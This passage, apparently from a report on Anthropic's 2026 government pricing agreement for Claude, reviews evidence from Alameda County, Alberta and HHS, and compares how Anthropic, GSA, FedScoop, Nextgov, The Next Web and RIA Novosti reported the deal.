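Alameda County, California, describes a similar migration in more detail in *AI-Powered Application Solutions*. The county reports moving 20 old web pages to a new system in two weeks, compared with an estimated six months by hand. Its staff wrote their coding standards into a file that Claude Code reads before working on a project. Claude then converted each page, generated tests and recorded what it had changed.

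The county says this was 13 times faster, but it is comparing an actual result with an estimate, as in Anthropic's unnamed case. Other governments can at least see how Alameda did it and ask about the result.

The technology ministry of Alberta, a Canadian province, maintains about 1,280 applications and 3,400 code repositories, according to Anthropic's case study. The minister, Nate Glubish, said the province had used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in hours, when a traditional approach would have taken years. Alberta has also published technical white papers about its work with Claude, so outside engineers can examine more than the minister's statement.

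Government AI is rarely measured independently, and Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found this to be true in most states. Axios' *AI use booms in states, with mixed results* (2026) reports that Utah is one of the seven leading states in that assessment, and that AI may create more work for government staff before it brings real results.

Code for America also works with Anthropic. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* describes a Claude-based tool that answers caseworkers' questions about food benefits. StateScoop dates the partnership to May 2026, the month after the assessment. The partnership does not seem a strong reason to doubt the finding, because the finding is unflattering to companies that sell AI to states.

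The public evidence on Claude in federal agencies is mostly what officials and staff have told reporters. HHS would be a good place to measure Claude's effects, because the department introduced it, withdrew it and then brought it back. Comparing how long similar tasks took in each period would be imperfect, but better than asking staff to guess.

### How the press reported the deal

Anthropic opened its announcement with the 40% discount and said in the same paragraph that state and local governments could also get it. It did not mention the $1 price that was about to end, or the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. GSA put the discounted, consumption-based pricing in the title of its own release.

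Trade reporters gave more attention to the $1 offer that agencies were losing. Wilkinson's article in FedScoop began with the offer's approaching end. Robles, in Nextgov/FCW, also reported when it would expire, compared the new discount with OpenAI's 50%, and mentioned HHS's plan to buy Claude without a competition. Constantin relayed those points in The Next Web, a European technology outlet, but led with the 40% discount.

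The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti also covered the story in a short report, *Anthropic расширила сотрудничество с правительством США* (2026), which follows Anthropic's announcement closely.

| Account | $1 offer ending | State and local buyers | Usage figures | $1 billion estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wilkinson, FedScoop | Yes | No | No | No |
| Constantin, The Next Web | Yes | Yes | Yes, attributed to Anthropic | Yes, attributed to Anthropic |
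| RIA Novosti | No | Yes | Yes, attributed to Anthropic | Yes, as "up to" $1 billion |

Both outlets that repeated the usage figures attributed them to Anthropic. Constantin also kept the detail that Utah's developers "said" they had saved the time. But both outlets presented the $1 billion as Anthropic's own estimate, although the company did not say who had made it.

RIA Novosti reported that use of Claude for Government had grown eightfold since February, but did not mention the Pentagon dispute or the president's order that same month for agencies to stop using Claude. Wilkinson did not mention the growth and gave the dispute one sentence, adding that Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government appeared to be solid.

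Wilkinson was also the only one of the three to cite outside analysts, who warned about unpredictable bills. None of the three reports gives a starting number for the growth or the list price before the 40% discount, and none mentions asking Anthropic for either.

Later coverage moved on to individual purchases and rival offers, particularly HHS's no-bid plan and Google's extension of its $0.47 price in November. By early December, little commentary on the October agreement itself had been published.
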